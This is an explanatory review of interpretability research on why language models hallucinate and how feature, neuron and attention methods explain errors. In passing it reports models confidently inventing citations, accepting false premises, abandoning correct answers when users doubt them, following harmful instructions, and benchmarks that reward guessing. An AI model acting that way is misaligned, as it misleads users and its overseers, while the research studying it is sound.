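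A model can have information about what it knows and still report it badly. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a given player or film, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. In the chat model, they also found a feature that distinguished questions the model was about to get wrong from those it was about to get right. On ordinary text, the feature was active on phrases such as "for reasons unknown". As a detector of errors, it had an AUROC of 0.73, meaning that a randomly chosen wrong answer scored higher than a randomly chosen right one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

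### When the signal to decline is too weak

If models have information about what they don't know, one might expect them to use it more often. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tried to find the heads and MLP layers that settle the matter in ten open models, with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. They gave the models questions with no known answer, passages that didn't contain the requested information, and questions that needed several documents, one of which was missing. For each question, they measured a margin just before the model wrote anything:

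$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{decline}}$$

The margin is the highest logit among tokens that would begin an answer minus the highest among tokens that would begin a reply such as "I don't know". If these logits are 12 and 9, the margin is 3 and the model is about to answer. The sign of the margin matched what the model went on to do 97.6% of the time. The researchers also calculated how much each head and each MLP layer raised or lowered the margin.

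The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, and it separated them from answerable ones with an average AUROC of 0.81. But it was still positive on 27% of the unanswerable questions. The models had some information about when to decline, but it didn't always outweigh whatever favored answering.

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the components responsible by putting an adjustable gate on every head and MLP layer. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while also pushing all the gates open in one run and closed in another. A component counted as part of the circuit if its gate resisted this pressure. The circuits typically contained about 5% of a model's components. On average, a quarter of these were MLP layers, even though each layer of a model has many heads and only one MLP. A study of attention heads alone would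 therefore miss an important part of the decision.

Components that favoured answering generally came earlier than those that favoured declining. When a model did decline, the margin in favour of answering turned sharply negative only in the last fifth of the layers. Amplifying the components that favoured declining by up to three times reduced the rate of unsupported answers from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the rate of needless refusals from 32.0% to 41.5%. Some unsupported answers remained even when these components were amplified a thousandfold.

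The labels are hard to take literally, because removing the components that supposedly promoted answering made the models answer more often. Nguyen and colleagues found that the margin also distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions less well without these components, so they evidently do more than push towards an answer. Adding up the contributions also loses information. A small classifier that took each contribution as a separate input chose correctly between answering and declining 81% of the time, about 12 percentage points more often than a choice based on the margin.

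Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default and recognition has to suppress the refusal, whereas in these ten models the inclination to answer builds up first and the correction comes late. These findings may be compatible, since the studies cover different models and one analyzes features while the other analyzes whole components. But it would be risky to assume every language model declines by default. Nguyen and colleagues studied only questions the model should have declined, not wrong answers to answerable questions.

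### Neurons that predict false answers

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, searched the MLP layers for individual neurons that predict hallucinations. They asked each model trivia questions, ten times per question, and kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without ever declining. On the words that gave the answer, they measured the size of each neuron's contribution relative to its MLP layer's whole output. They then trained a classifier on these measurements to use as few neurons as possible. It needed fewer than one neuron in 1,000, and about one in 100,000 in two of the larger models.

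In Llama 3.3 70B, this classifier correctly judged 82.7% of answers to new trivia questions, compared with 68.4% for a classifier that used the same number of random neurons. On questions about invented things, such as who manufactures a made-up medicine, it reached 96.7%. The method was less reliable in Llama 3.1 8B, where it scored 43.1% on invented things, lower than the classifier that used random neurons. Since random neurons also predicted errors fairly well in several models, information about a coming error is probably spread over much of the network, and the selected neurons are a convenient way to detect it.

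Gao and colleagues then multiplied these neurons' activations by factors between 0 and 3. Larger factors generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise, such as by describing a cat's feathers, to give up correct answers when the user expressed doubt, and to follow harmful instructions. The trend had exceptions at intermediate factors. The researchers concluded that the neurons promote compliance in general, with invented facts as one consequence. A user who asks a question expects an answer, so a compliant model supplies one.

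Their remaining test shows why we shouldn't call these "hallucination neurons". Gao and colleagues counted a model as too compliant if it accepted misleading information in the prompt. But the model should accept it when the user wants to know what a document says, as in the example of the Olympics on Mars. Turning these neurons down could therefore reduce one kind of hallucination and increase the other. Gao and colleagues say that simply suppressing the neurons is too crude.

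The neurons seem to acquire this role during pretraining, the stage before fine-tuning. Classifiers trained on the chat models also predicted errors in the corresponding base models well above chance, and fine-tuning had generally changed the selected neurons less than others. So at least some of the tendency to hallucinate comes from pretraining.

### False answers from genuine recall

These neurons separated questions a model reliably gets right from questions it reliably gets wrong. A detector could do well on that test by detecting whether the model is recalling anything at all. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that detectors based on internal states mostly work this way.

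A model's false answer can be nearly random, or it can come from a real association that is the wrong one for the question. A model that has no information about Brenda Johnston may complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", more or less at random. If it completes the same sentence about Barack Obama with "Chicago", it is using a real association, since the two names often occur together in its training data, but that association isn't about where he was born.

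Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors by blocking attention to the person's name and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. They counted an error as an *associated* hallucination if the predictions changed more than the average for correct answers, and as *unassociated* otherwise. Of Llama 3 8B's 8,787 errors, 1,406 (16%) were associated.

Inside the model, associated hallucinations looked much like correct recall, with information flowing strongly from the name to the final position in both cases. This similarity is weak evidence by itself because, as the researchers acknowledge, they had selected the errors by blocking that flow. When they disturbed the model's representations of the name and of the final position, the same layers mattered for associated hallucinations as for correct answers, and the effects were much weaker for unassociated hallucinations.

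They then trained detectors to tell each kind of hallucination from correct answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3 8B:

| What the detector reads | Unassociated hallucinations | Associated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Attention from the final position to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Residual stream at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Residual stream at the final position | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |

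A detector with a high overall score may therefore recognise random guesses but miss most of the errors that resemble real memories. These errors, called associated hallucinations, are more misleading because the model gives them confidently and they tend to concern famous subjects. They made up 14% of all answers about the most popular subjects, compared with 1% for the least popular.

Training a model to decline to answer had the same difficulty. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to decline questions that led to unassociated hallucinations. It then declined 82% of new questions of that kind but only 28% of those that led to associated hallucinations, and it also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it on associated hallucinations instead, it declined only 33% of new questions that led to them.

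The false Karpathy citation looks like an associated hallucination, since the model recognised the name and named a paper from the right field. But its known-answer features were weaker than for Michael Jordan, so its internal state contained some sign that the answer might be wrong. Cheang and colleagues tested a few detectors on short completions by two small open models, and even there the best one did better than chance. Their results are good evidence that common detectors measure recall more than truth, but a better detector might still find signs of falsehood inside a model.

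### What attention can predict

The best evidence for attention concerns the other kind of error, where the model contradicts or goes beyond a text that the user supplied. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, guessed that a model is more likely to make such errors when it attends to its own writing and neglects the source. For every head, at every step, they calculated a lookback ratio:

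$$R = \frac{A_{\text{source}}}{A_{\text{source}} + A_{\text{new}}}$$

$A_{\text{source}}$ is the average attention weight on each token of the supplied text, and $A_{\text{new}}$ is the average on each token the model has written so far. Suppose a head gives a total weight of 0.6 to a 100-token article and 0.4 to the ten tokens of the summary written so far. The averages are 0.006 and 0.04, so the ratio is 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.04), or about 0.13. The ratio is low even though most of the weight is on the article, because the average summary token gets far more weight than the average article token.

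Llama 2 7B Chat has 1,024 heads, so each step produces 1,024 ratios. Chuang and colleagues averaged each head's ratios over a stretch of text and trained a simple classifier to predict whether the source supported that stretch. They used GPT-4o to label 1,000 news summaries and 2,655 answers to questions about given passages. In a check on 70 summaries, people agreed with GPT-4o's labels 97% of the time.

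The detector had an AUROC of 0.91 on question answering and 0.85 on summaries, without retraining for the summaries. A classifier that used the model's full internal state at one of its best layers scored 0.91 and 0.84, so the attention weights alone were about as informative.

Those scores are for stretches of text that someone had already marked for judging. In ordinary use nobody has marked them, so Chuang and colleagues also tested the detectors on text divided into chunks of eight tokens. On question answering, the attention detector then scored 0.87 and the internal-state classifier 0.97. On summaries, which neither had seen in training, the attention detector scored higher, at 0.66 to the classifier's 0.58, but neither did very well.

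The detector can also improve a model's writing. Chuang and colleagues had the model generate eight possible continuations at a time and kept the one the detector rated best. Among 1,000 summaries of news articles, the number with unsupported content fell from 510 to 414. However, this method selects from text the model has already generated and doesn't change the model's attention, so it doesn't show that low attention to the source *causes* the errors. A model might instead attend less to the source because it has already begun to write from memory.

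*LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) later made such detectors more general by introducing one that works on models it wasn't trained on. In tests on sixteen models and six datasets, it outperformed every alternative tested at detecting hallucinations and attempts to bypass safeguards, by up to 14 points of AUROC on a scale from 0 to 100. The detector also uses the probabilities the model gave to its tokens, so its performance can't be attributed to attention alone.

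Bar-Shalom and colleagues also compared lookback ratios in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. For the same hallucinated token, the ratios of heads in matching positions had a correlation of only 0.04. One head in layer 30 had nearly the highest possible ratio in Llama, while the head in the same position in Mistral had a ratio near zero. Heads in matching positions need not behave alike, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two of them, along with their weights, would not change the model's output. So a head's usefulness to a detector in one model does not predict the usefulness of the head with the same number in another.

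Researchers have also tried to use attention to detect errors in recalled facts. Yüksekgönül and colleagues proposed in 2024 that strong attention to the subject of a question is a sign of a correct answer. This fits Ferrando and colleagues' finding that attention heads in Gemma attend more to familiar names. Cheang and colleagues built an attention detector based on this proposal, and it detected unassociated hallucinations far better than associated ones. Strong attention to "Obama" shows that the model is using information it has stored about Obama, but that information may be wrong for the question.

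Attention only has to vary with errors to be useful for detecting them, but explaining an error requires finding what produced it. If a model answers 1998 although the document says that Google was founded in 2001, a low lookback ratio would be a useful warning. To explain the answer, a researcher would have to find out whether any head copied "2001" to the final position, which components raised the logit of "1998", and whether changing those components changes the answer.

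### Why training leaves the fault in place

Even a complete circuit for the Karpathy answer would not explain why developers who want honest models keep producing ones that guess. Kalai and colleagues gave an explanation based on training in 2025 and published a revised version in *Nature* the following year (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*).

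Their argument begins with pretraining, and with the observation that producing valid statements is harder than recognising them. Any model that assigns probabilities to statements can also serve as a judge. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of plausible false statements. Now test this judge on a mixture of true statements and random false ones, half of each. Kalai and colleagues prove that

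$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model generates a false statement, $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the fraction of the test that the judge gets wrong, and $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures one kind of miscalibration, roughly how far the model's overall confidence differs from what the training data would justify. Pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ small.

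A question about a person's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is only about 0.005. If the judge is wrong on a quarter of the test and $\delta$ is negligible, the model must generate false statements at least 49% of the time. No judge can recognise the right date for a person whose birthday it has never seen, so a well-calibrated model will generate false birthdays even if its training data contains no errors.

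For arbitrary facts like these, they also prove a bound that depends on how often each fact occurs:

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|\mathcal{E}_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

$N$ is the number of training examples, $|\mathcal{E}_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to each question (364 for a birthday), and $\text{sr}$ is the share of examples whose question occurs only once with an answer. The bound holds with at least 99% probability. If 20% of 100 million examples are one-offs, the next two terms are about 0.005 and 0.015, so the error rate is at least about 18% when $\delta$ is zero. The idea comes from Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of things seen exactly once. If many birthdays appear only once in the training data, many others are probably missing from it.

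Neither proof involves attention, or even transformers. A model with a different architecture would face the same pressure to hallucinate if its training made it equally well calibrated.

However, the bounds don't make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates, though it predicts text very poorly. The bound based on one-off facts also doesn't explain every error. Titles of papers usually appear many times, on their authors' websites and in other papers' references, so this bound gives no reason to expect many mistakes about them. Yet models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be worse than a database at storing such a list. The Karpathy citation is one of these less well-explained errors.

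The second part of the argument is that testing after pretraining can reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday at random will be right about once in 365 attempts, so on average it scores higher than a model that admits ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for admitting ignorance. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong, but its accuracy was still slightly higher than GPT-5-mini's. GPT-5-mini made many fewer errors because it often declined to answer. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they can unintentionally select for guessing.

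Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in the question. If a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure, a correct answer can earn one point and a wrong one can lose three. The expected score of an answer with probability $p$ of being right is then $p - 3(1-p)$, which is positive only if $p$ is above 0.75.

Researchers used four leading models to test how scoring rules affect the evaluation of a simple method for reducing errors. Each model answered every question twice and declined to answer if its two answers disagreed. With this method, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on SimpleQA fell from 0.71 to 0.61, but its score rose from 0.43 to 0.52 under a rule that deducted a point for each error. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a method that made the model more reliable. When the questions included the scoring rule, a version of the method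 improved all four models' scores, whatever the penalty.

This is convincing evidence that common tests reward guessing, but less direct evidence that the reward *caused* any particular model to guess. According to *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), Kalai and colleagues name both a model's inability to retrieve a fact and its incentive to answer anyway, but don't separate the two experimentally. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides some support for the role of incentives. When reinforcement learning included a moderate reward for saying "I don't know", models gave significantly fewer wrong answers without severe damage to performance, particularly in larger models.

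Incentives also can't explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to name a paper by Batson but invented one for Karpathy, since the same training produced both replies. The replies differed because Karpathy's name activated the known-answer features in the model's circuit and Batson's didn't.

### Which explanation answers which question

Someone who asks why the model gave the false Karpathy citation could be asking any of these questions:

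| Question | Level that answers it | Answer in this case | What attention contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the model name this paper? | The model's stored associations, and the components that retrieve them | It was a plausible guess for a deep learning researcher. Lindsey and colleagues infer this and did not trace the choice in detail. | Heads bring information about the name to the position where the model writes its answer. |
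| Why didn't the model decline? | The circuit that connects recognition to refusal | Known-answer features were active and suppressed the "can't answer" features. Suppressing them eventually made the model decline. | Heads carry the signals, but the graph took their attention patterns as given. In Gemma 2, recognition itself changes attention. |
| Why did training leave this fault? | The training objective and the scoring of tests | Pretraining favours plausible completions, and most tests give no credit for "I don't know". Nobody has measured how much either contributed to this answer. | Nothing specific. The argument applies to models without attention too. |

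## Features, neurons and how far mechanistic explanations can be trusted

Lindsey and colleagues used "known-answer" features to explain Claude 3.5 Haiku's false Karpathy citation. The model has no components labelled that way, so they trained a second network to find such features in it. If that network misrepresents the model, so does the explanation. They needed units beyond attention heads because MLP layers do much of the processing of the information that heads carry. The neurons in those layers are the obvious units to add, since they are already there, but most researchers gave up on them years ago and built features to replace them. In 2026 some began to argue that this had been a mistake.

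### Three features in two numbers

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic's researchers explained that they had stopped treating the neuron as the natural unit because too many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things. They scored how well a person could interpret each neuron in a small one-layer model, on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, according to Cammarata, who started a project at OpenAI that automated such judgements. That project found in the same year that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

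Superposition would explain these results. Suppose a model has only two numbers in which to represent three features, and gives each feature a direction:

| Feature | Direction |
|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0) |
| apple | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| Paris | (−0.5, −0.87) |

The model reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction and replacing a negative result with zero. If the text is only about a dog, the activation is (1, 0). The dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the model correctly reads 1 for dog and 0 for the others. If the text mentions a dog and an apple, the two directions add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the model reads 0.5 for each. If all three features are present, the directions cancel and the model reads 0 for each.

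This arrangement therefore works well as long as the features rarely occur together, and most concepts are absent from most texts. But a researcher who looked at the first number alone would see it rise for dogs and fall for both apples and Paris, with no obvious reason. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave a tiny network 400 features to store and only 30 neurons. When the features were rare enough, the network stored more of them than it had neurons.

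### How to train a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the three features from the two numbers. It has many more units than the activation has numbers. For an activation $x$, it computes the strength of each feature, $f$, and then an approximation of the original, $\hat{x}$:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big((x - b)\,W_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = f\,W_{\text{dec}} + b$$

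ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The two matrices and the two offsets, $b$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$, start at arbitrary values. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text, save its activations, and adjust the autoencoder to reduce

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_m f_m$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. (Researchers also fix the length of each feature's direction in $W_{\text{dec}}$, since otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making every $f_m$ tiny and every direction long.)

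If the autoencoder has learned the three directions in the table and its offsets are zero, it reconstructs (1, 0) exactly, as one unit of dog. It reconstructs (0.5, 0.87) as half a unit each of dog and apple. These add up to only (0.25, 0.43), a squared error of 0.25. So even an autoencoder with the right features can fail to reconstruct an activation.

Neither term rewards the autoencoder for finding features that people can understand or that the language model uses. Researchers hope that sparse features will have both properties, but have to check this afterwards.

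An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the model, but it doesn't show how an MLP layer turned one set of features into another. Researchers train transcoders for that. A transcoder takes an MLP layer's input and learns to reproduce its output (nuppal, 2026, *Tracing Feature Circuits*). It is trained much like an autoencoder, except that the error compares $\hat{x}$ with the layer's output instead of its input. Researchers can then replace the layer with the transcoder and study a few active features instead of thousands of neurons.

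Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, each of which reads from one layer and can write to all later ones. Even transcoders for small models are large. In Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, the transcoders for GPT-2 small had 589,824 features, 64 for every number in each layer's residual stream.

### How to build an attribution graph

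With a trained transcoder, Lindsey and colleagues build an attribution graph for one prompt as follows.

1. They run the original model on the prompt and save its activations and attention patterns.
2. They replace the MLP layers with the transcoder but keep the saved attention patterns.
3. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real one, they add an error node that makes up the difference. If an MLP layer wrote (2, 1) and the transcoder wrote (1.8, 1.3), the error node supplies (0.2, −0.3).
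4. They calculate how much each feature contributed to each later feature and to the output. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the contribution is just the first feature's strength multiplied by a number for that connection. A feature of strength 2 with a connection of 0.4 contributes 0.8.
5. They remove the features and connections that had little effect, and group the remaining features by meaning. This last part they do by hand.

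The error nodes make the substitute's output exactly match the model's, but nobody can interpret them. If most of the influence on an answer comes from error nodes, the graph reproduces the answer without explaining it.

Given the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected the model to improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". They also tried suppressing the planned words and adding a feature for "green" at each token in turn, which had an effect only at the line break.

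An attention map couldn't have shown this plan. Some head must have carried the information from the line break to the later words, but a map would show only that the head attended to a line break, not that the information there concerned a word for an animal. In the graphs, earlier positions often matter mainly in the early layers, while the final position matters throughout. Lindsey and colleagues take this to mean that heads often fetch what the model needs early on, and that much of the remaining computation happens at the final position.

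Graphs can also show several mechanisms working at once. When the model named the capital of the state containing Dallas, one path ran through Texas, as the California experiment confirmed, and another connected Dallas directly to Austin. An explanation that included only the path through Texas would be correct but omit part of what produced the answer.

Useless connections between features make it hard to read a model's connections once for all prompts, instead of drawing a new graph for each one. Even perfect features would have these useless connections, which Turner and colleagues looked for, because the residual stream they share has too few dimensions to keep them apart. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections join features that were never active together in millions of tokens.

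### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published examples from these successes and say that even those examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed the features or because the model didn't always plan.

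This matters most when a graph contains nothing suspicious. The researchers say there is a very significant chance that their method would miss a computation relevant to safety, so finding no problem should only slightly reduce one's worry that a model is dangerous. Finding no sign of a bad plan is much weaker evidence than finding the word "rabbit" and changing the poem.

The features themselves lose information. According to *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), replacing a model's residual stream at just one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually made the model predict text as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Using autoencoders at several layers, as a circuit requires, could make the predictions even worse. Bushnaq complains that papers obscure this by reporting the loss on an ordinary scale, although a rise from 1.5 to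 2.0 is far more serious than one from 4.5 to 5.0. In the comments, Leo Gao and Neel Nanda largely agreed, but Nanda pointed out that a loss is hard to convert accurately into computing power.

In March 2025, Nanda's own team at Google DeepMind reported an even more discouraging practical test in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. The team tried to detect harmful intent in users' messages. An ordinary probe on the residual stream was almost perfect, even on kinds of message absent from its training data. A probe limited to one autoencoder feature could not even fit the training data. One using about 20 features did well on similar messages but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

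The team also trained an ordinary probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction. It did worse on unfamiliar messages than the same kind of probe trained on the original activations, so the autoencoder had discarded information that the task needed. The autoencoder's features might still be useful for discovering something nobody was looking for. But here the researchers knew what they were looking for, and the features were a worse guide to it than a simple probe on the original activations.

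### About a hundred neurons for a verb

If features lose information, researchers might do better by returning to neurons. Arora and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model should give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The parents", and the reverse after "The parent". Harder examples put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The researchers scored each neuron by how much it contributed to making the correct verb more likely than the wrong one, and took the highest-scoring neurons as the circuit.

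To evaluate it, they replaced the activations of some neurons with their averages and measured the difference between the logits of the two verbs. Write $m(M)$ for this difference in the full model, $m(C)$ when only the circuit's neurons work normally, $m(\overline{C})$ when only the other neurons do, and $m(\varnothing)$ when none do. Then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

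A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it does everything the model does, and a completeness of 0, because nothing outside it can perform the task. For instance, if the four differences are 3, 2.8, 0.7 and 0.5, the scores are 0.92 and 0.08.

About 100 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons were enough to control the verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores. Circuits of autoencoder features were no smaller. Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because they used the output of the MLP layer, after $W_{\text{out}}$ has mixed the neurons together, instead of the neurons' own activations. Circuits built from those outputs had to be about 100 times as large. A better way of assigning credit closed the remaining gap between neurons and autoencoder features.

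The tests switched off neurons and left the attention heads running. This makes sense, because something has to carry the information that "secretaries" is plural to the position of the verb, but it means that the hundred neurons are only part of the mechanism.

Arora and colleagues also traced the Dallas question, in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They found a circuit of 257 neurons and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These 23 fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude with a transcoder. Changing the activity of five of these groups changed the answer, but changing the "state" group did not. For most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron that promotes capitals could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

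This is good evidence that different methods can lead to the same explanation, but weaker evidence that the circuit is easy to read, because a person chose the 23 neurons. Arora and colleagues also say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons to interpret easily.

### Are neural networks already clean?

Cammarata's October 2026 essay goes further than Arora and colleagues. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, he estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that represents one thing when positive and another when negative counts as two poles with one main job each.

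The essay explains this by arguing that neurons grow through what Cammarata calls recursive generalisation. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it responded to unrelated things. Cammarata also withdraws the main example from *Zoom In*, in which a car feature seemed to be stored among dog neurons. If the network had stored it there, a later part of the network should have read it back out, but none does. He knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

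The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which a stricter judge could call separate jobs. Cammarata acknowledges this and warns against treating the figure as precise. Another method can give a different impression. *NeuronScope* (2026) deliberately divides each neuron's behaviour into clusters, and separates one neuron's response to causation from its response to prepositions.

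Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) supplied more systematic evidence in November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each MLP layer consists of many small networks ("experts"), only a few of which run on each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the active experts' neurons to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single function, or one that mattered far more than the neuron's other functions.

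They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions. Given only the description, another model could tell a passage that activated the neuron from random text 95% of the time. This test is fairly easy because random text is usually about something else. In a harder test, they switched the neuron off and put back activations predicted from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. A model given the descriptions could also write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which suggests that the descriptions capture what those neurons respond to.

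Two weeks later, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reported similar results from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and John the Gospel writer. The two are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

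Facts were still spread over many neurons, and the researchers usually had to change many of them to make the model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented related concepts, so a person could make sense of them. In a companion study of practical uses, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. Autoencoder features had likewise done worse than simple probes of this kind in DeepMind's test.

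The Goodfire result on weak neurons came from only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each needs per token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number needed still rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. The paper also found that Tigges and colleagues had left untouched one expert that runs on every token. Counting that expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule, not 7.8%.

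If every one of those 286,000 neurons had a clear one-line description, the model would be easier to read, but someone who wanted to know why it invented a citation would still have to work out which neurons mattered and how they combined. This is the main reason critics were unmoved by the essay. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Potts said the essay doesn't make the underlying problems any easier, and Hilton said it gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

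Features would still be needed even if neurons were free of superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a model at full capacity should use something like superposition in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. The stream needs far more compression. In Llama 3.1 8B it has 4,096 numbers, while each of the 32 MLP layers has 14,336 neurons. Superposition in both places would also create too much interference. If this is right, researchers may need neurons to describe what an MLP layer computes and feature directions to describe what passes between layers.

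### What a good score leaves open

A circuit's faithfulness and completeness scores measure only whether it contains the right parts, whichever units it is built from. The scores are based on comparing outputs, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi would call behavioural faithfulness, so they would be the same even if all the labels for what the parts do were wrong.

A feature's label can be wrong even when it fits every text that activates the feature. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel and colleagues asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features that both seemed to mean "green". Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other did nothing. The second feature connected mainly to features for colour codes in web pages. When they asked for the code for green, suppressing this second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

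They then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar-looking features and asked which feature in each group would change an answer. A perfect score was 0, and guessing averages 0.5. When given the texts that most activated each feature, which researchers usually use to name features, the model scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. Adding the tokens that each feature promotes and its connections to later features improved the score to 0.355, which is still far from reliable.

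Interventions are a better test, but some confirm less than they appear to. When Lindsey and colleagues suppress a feature, they hold activations up to a chosen layer at values consistent with the graph, so the direct effects before that layer match the graph automatically. After that layer, the graph may omit a stronger mechanism or show a chain of steps that the model doesn't have. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. The strongest tests also involve a specific prediction, because a prediction that the answer will become "Sacramento" is much less likely to be right by accident than a prediction that it will stop being "Austin".

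### Several circuits for one network

Several different explanations of the same network can pass the same tests. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. The networks computed simple logical functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Many different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit often had many possible interpretations. Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network didn't produce a unique explanation either, because several algorithms fitted, and the same algorithm could fit in different places.

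For example, imagine a network with two halves that each detect when exactly one of two inputs is on. One half checks that at least one input is on and that they aren't both on. The other checks separately for "only the first" and "only the second". A final neuron outputs yes if either half does. Each half alone gives the right answer for all four input combinations, so each has a faithfulness of 1, although they use different methods. The completeness test would show that an explanation covering only one half is missing something, because the other half still works when that one is removed. But the test can't determine what the parts mean. If a neuron's activation is 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four combinations, it could be counting the inputs that are on or detecting that at least one is. If the rest of the network responds only to whether the activation is above zero, both descriptions predict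 the same output.

A large language model receives far more than four different inputs, so researchers have many more chances to find one where two explanations disagree. But it also has far more components from which to build rival explanations, so it isn't clear that the problem shrinks with scale. In GPT-2 small, a smaller circuit for the Mary and John sentences came closer to the full model's result than the circuit with all 26 heads.

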